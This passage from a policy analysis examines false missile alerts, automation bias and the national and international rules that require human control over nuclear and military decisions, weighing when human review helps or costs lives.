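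A confirmation step does little to stop a false alert when the operator believes the alarm, as happened in Hawaii on 13 January 2018. During a drill, a worker at the state's emergency agency heard a recording that included both "exercise, exercise, exercise" and "this is not a drill". He thought the attack was real, selected the live alert, and clicked yes when prompted to confirm. The agency took 38 minutes to send a correction to people's phones, and it later required two people to approve an alert. A second person can catch a misheard message, but two people looking at the same false display may both believe it.

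Other checks may weaken in a crisis even if no one formally decides to relax them. The Missile Warning Center corrects false regional reports on a conference call. According to the instructions, however, some users may not answer during a real event, and participants are allowed to leave the call for more urgent work. Anyone who doesn't answer or leaves early could miss the correction.

The workload may grow at the same time. Hayes writes that as tensions rose in the early 1980s, routine conferences about missile launches more than doubled from their late-1970s level, while conferences to evaluate possible threats quadrupled. The same number of officers would then have a quarter as much time for each evaluation.

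The instructions include one safeguard against haste. If a fault is producing false reports, the station must prevent more from going out, and may switch off its outgoing messages if necessary. But someone has to recognise the fault first, and a station that goes silent by mistake can't warn anyone of a real attack.

### What the human-control rules require

Several commitments say that people must stay in control of nuclear decisions or the use of force.

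| Rule | Whom it binds | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| US-China statement on nuclear decisions, November 2024 | Nobody legally; both governments affirmed it | What counts as control, and which software may shape the advice |
| US Nuclear Posture Review, 2022 | The US executive branch, until a president changes the policy | How accurate the information behind a decision must be |
| US defence law for fiscal year 2025 | Sets national policy on AI and nuclear safeguards | Standards for sensor data |
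| Pentagon Directive 3000.09 | The US military, when it develops or uses autonomous weapons | Most software that only recommends targets |
| UN General Assembly resolutions on AI and autonomous weapons | Nobody legally | Definitions, inspections and penalties |
| Duty under the law of war to verify targets | Everyone who plans or decides on an attack | How much checking is feasible when time is short |

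The joint statement on human control that President Biden and President Xi Jinping made in Lima covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons, so software could still detect the launch, estimate the chance of an attack and rank the responses. As far as the speakers on a Lawfare podcast knew, President Trump had not rescinded the statement. Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* points out that human control has no agreed definitions or accountability mechanisms, and that nuclear-armed states have not held sustained talks on how to apply it. The association wants a formal commitment, ideally a binding one.

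The two governments have since agreed to broader talks on AI. On 25 September 2026, after Trump met Xi, the United States announced a channel for AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*. The next exchange was due by November. Such a channel could help one side explain that a strange signal came from a software fault, but it would not by itself limit what either side's warning software is allowed to do.

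The American posture review promises more than the joint statement because it also covers actions critical to "informing" a nuclear decision, which could include an officer's assessment of a launch warning. But the officer could meet the requirement by approving a false report. The 2025 defence law adds that AI should not compromise the checking of communications from commanders or the need for positive human action to carry out a president's decision. Neither document specifies how reliable a warning must be.

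It's unclear how the Pentagon applies these policies. A senior official told Politico that the administration supports human control over nuclear weapons, according to Futurism. In the same article, Jon Wolfsthal of the Federation of American Scientists said he could find no standing Pentagon guidance on whether or how to use AI in nuclear command. Classified guidance may exist, but outsiders can't assess it.

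Directive 3000.09 requires realistic testing of autonomous weapons, including against opponents who adapt. But it governs weapons, so an advisory program like Maven largely falls outside it.

In December 2024, 166 countries at the United Nations voted for a resolution calling for more talks on autonomous weapons, and three voted against. The United States opposed a similar resolution in 2025. Later that year, more than 110 countries supported the General Assembly's first resolution on AI in nuclear command, which called for human control, but the United States and Russia voted against it. These resolutions put political pressure on governments but create no legal duties.

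Some diplomatic texts address automation bias. Kahn and colleagues cite a non-binding declaration on military AI, endorsed by nearly 60 countries as of October 2024. It calls for training so that people understand a system's limits and can reduce the risk of automation bias. A draft from UN talks on autonomous weapons in May 2025 also calls for measures to detect and correct such bias. Neither text sets a minimum time for review or requires a second source of information.

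The rule most relevant to false data comes from a 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions, which requires people who plan an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is military. The United States never ratified the protocol, but it accepts a duty to take feasible precautions. Software doesn't remove that duty, and it may make more checks feasible. For example, a commander has less excuse for not comparing old and new images of a building if a program can do it in seconds.

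Governments may also have a reason to give up some human control, because an automated system could give them more bargaining power. Schwartz and Horowitz asked 117 British members of parliament about an imaginary Russian nuclear threat over Estonia. The members were about nine percentage points less willing to defy the threat if Russia's computers would launch automatically.

The experiment did not test automation bias, because participants had no machine's answer to check. It did find that automation raised the perceived chance of an accidental launch by about 13 percentage points in a separate sample of 800 members of the British public. Among the members of parliament, the difference was under two points and not statistically significant. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that policymakers may have more faith in a government's testing than the public does.

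### When people cause the error or respond too slowly

Adding a person does not always make a system more accurate. People loaded the training tape at NORAD in 1979 and started the Soviet radar simulation in 1978. Kahn and colleagues cite the USS Vincennes as a case of algorithm aversion, because its crew rejected correct information from the ship's computer. A program that checked the crew's conclusions could have helped. In CSIS's *PONI Live Debate* discussion, one speaker argued that AI is suitable for almost all of nuclear command, except authorising a launch without human supervision.

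Review can also do harm by rejecting correct targets. Suppose a program proposes 1,000 targets, 100 of them wrong, and reviewers remove half the wrong ones and 10 per cent of the right ones. They prevent 50 mistaken strikes and lose 90 valid targets. That is worthwhile if a mistaken strike would kill civilians and the valid targets can wait until tomorrow, but much worse if those targets are launchers about to fire on a city.

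People can die if missile defences respond too slowly. An anti-ship missile flying at 300 metres a second covers 20 km in 67 seconds, so a one-minute review would leave about seven seconds to stop it. Two Iraqi missiles killed 37 sailors on the American frigate USS Stark in 1987, when its automatic close-in gun was on standby. In Kyiv in October 2026, the sirens sounded only after several explosions.

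The appropriate amount of review therefore depends on whether anyone can undo the action. A siren can sound on a single infrared detection, because a later message can cancel it. An automatic gun may need to fire within seconds, but its crew can turn automatic mode off when friendly or civilian aircraft are near. Nobody can recall a nuclear missile after launch. A declaration by Nobel laureates, quoted in Angry Planet's *Which Way to Armageddon?*, calls for more time to check whether information is reliable, and for at least two people to take part in any decision to use nuclear force. The second person would help most if they had a separate source of information, and leaders would have the extra time only if their forces could survive an attack without launching first.
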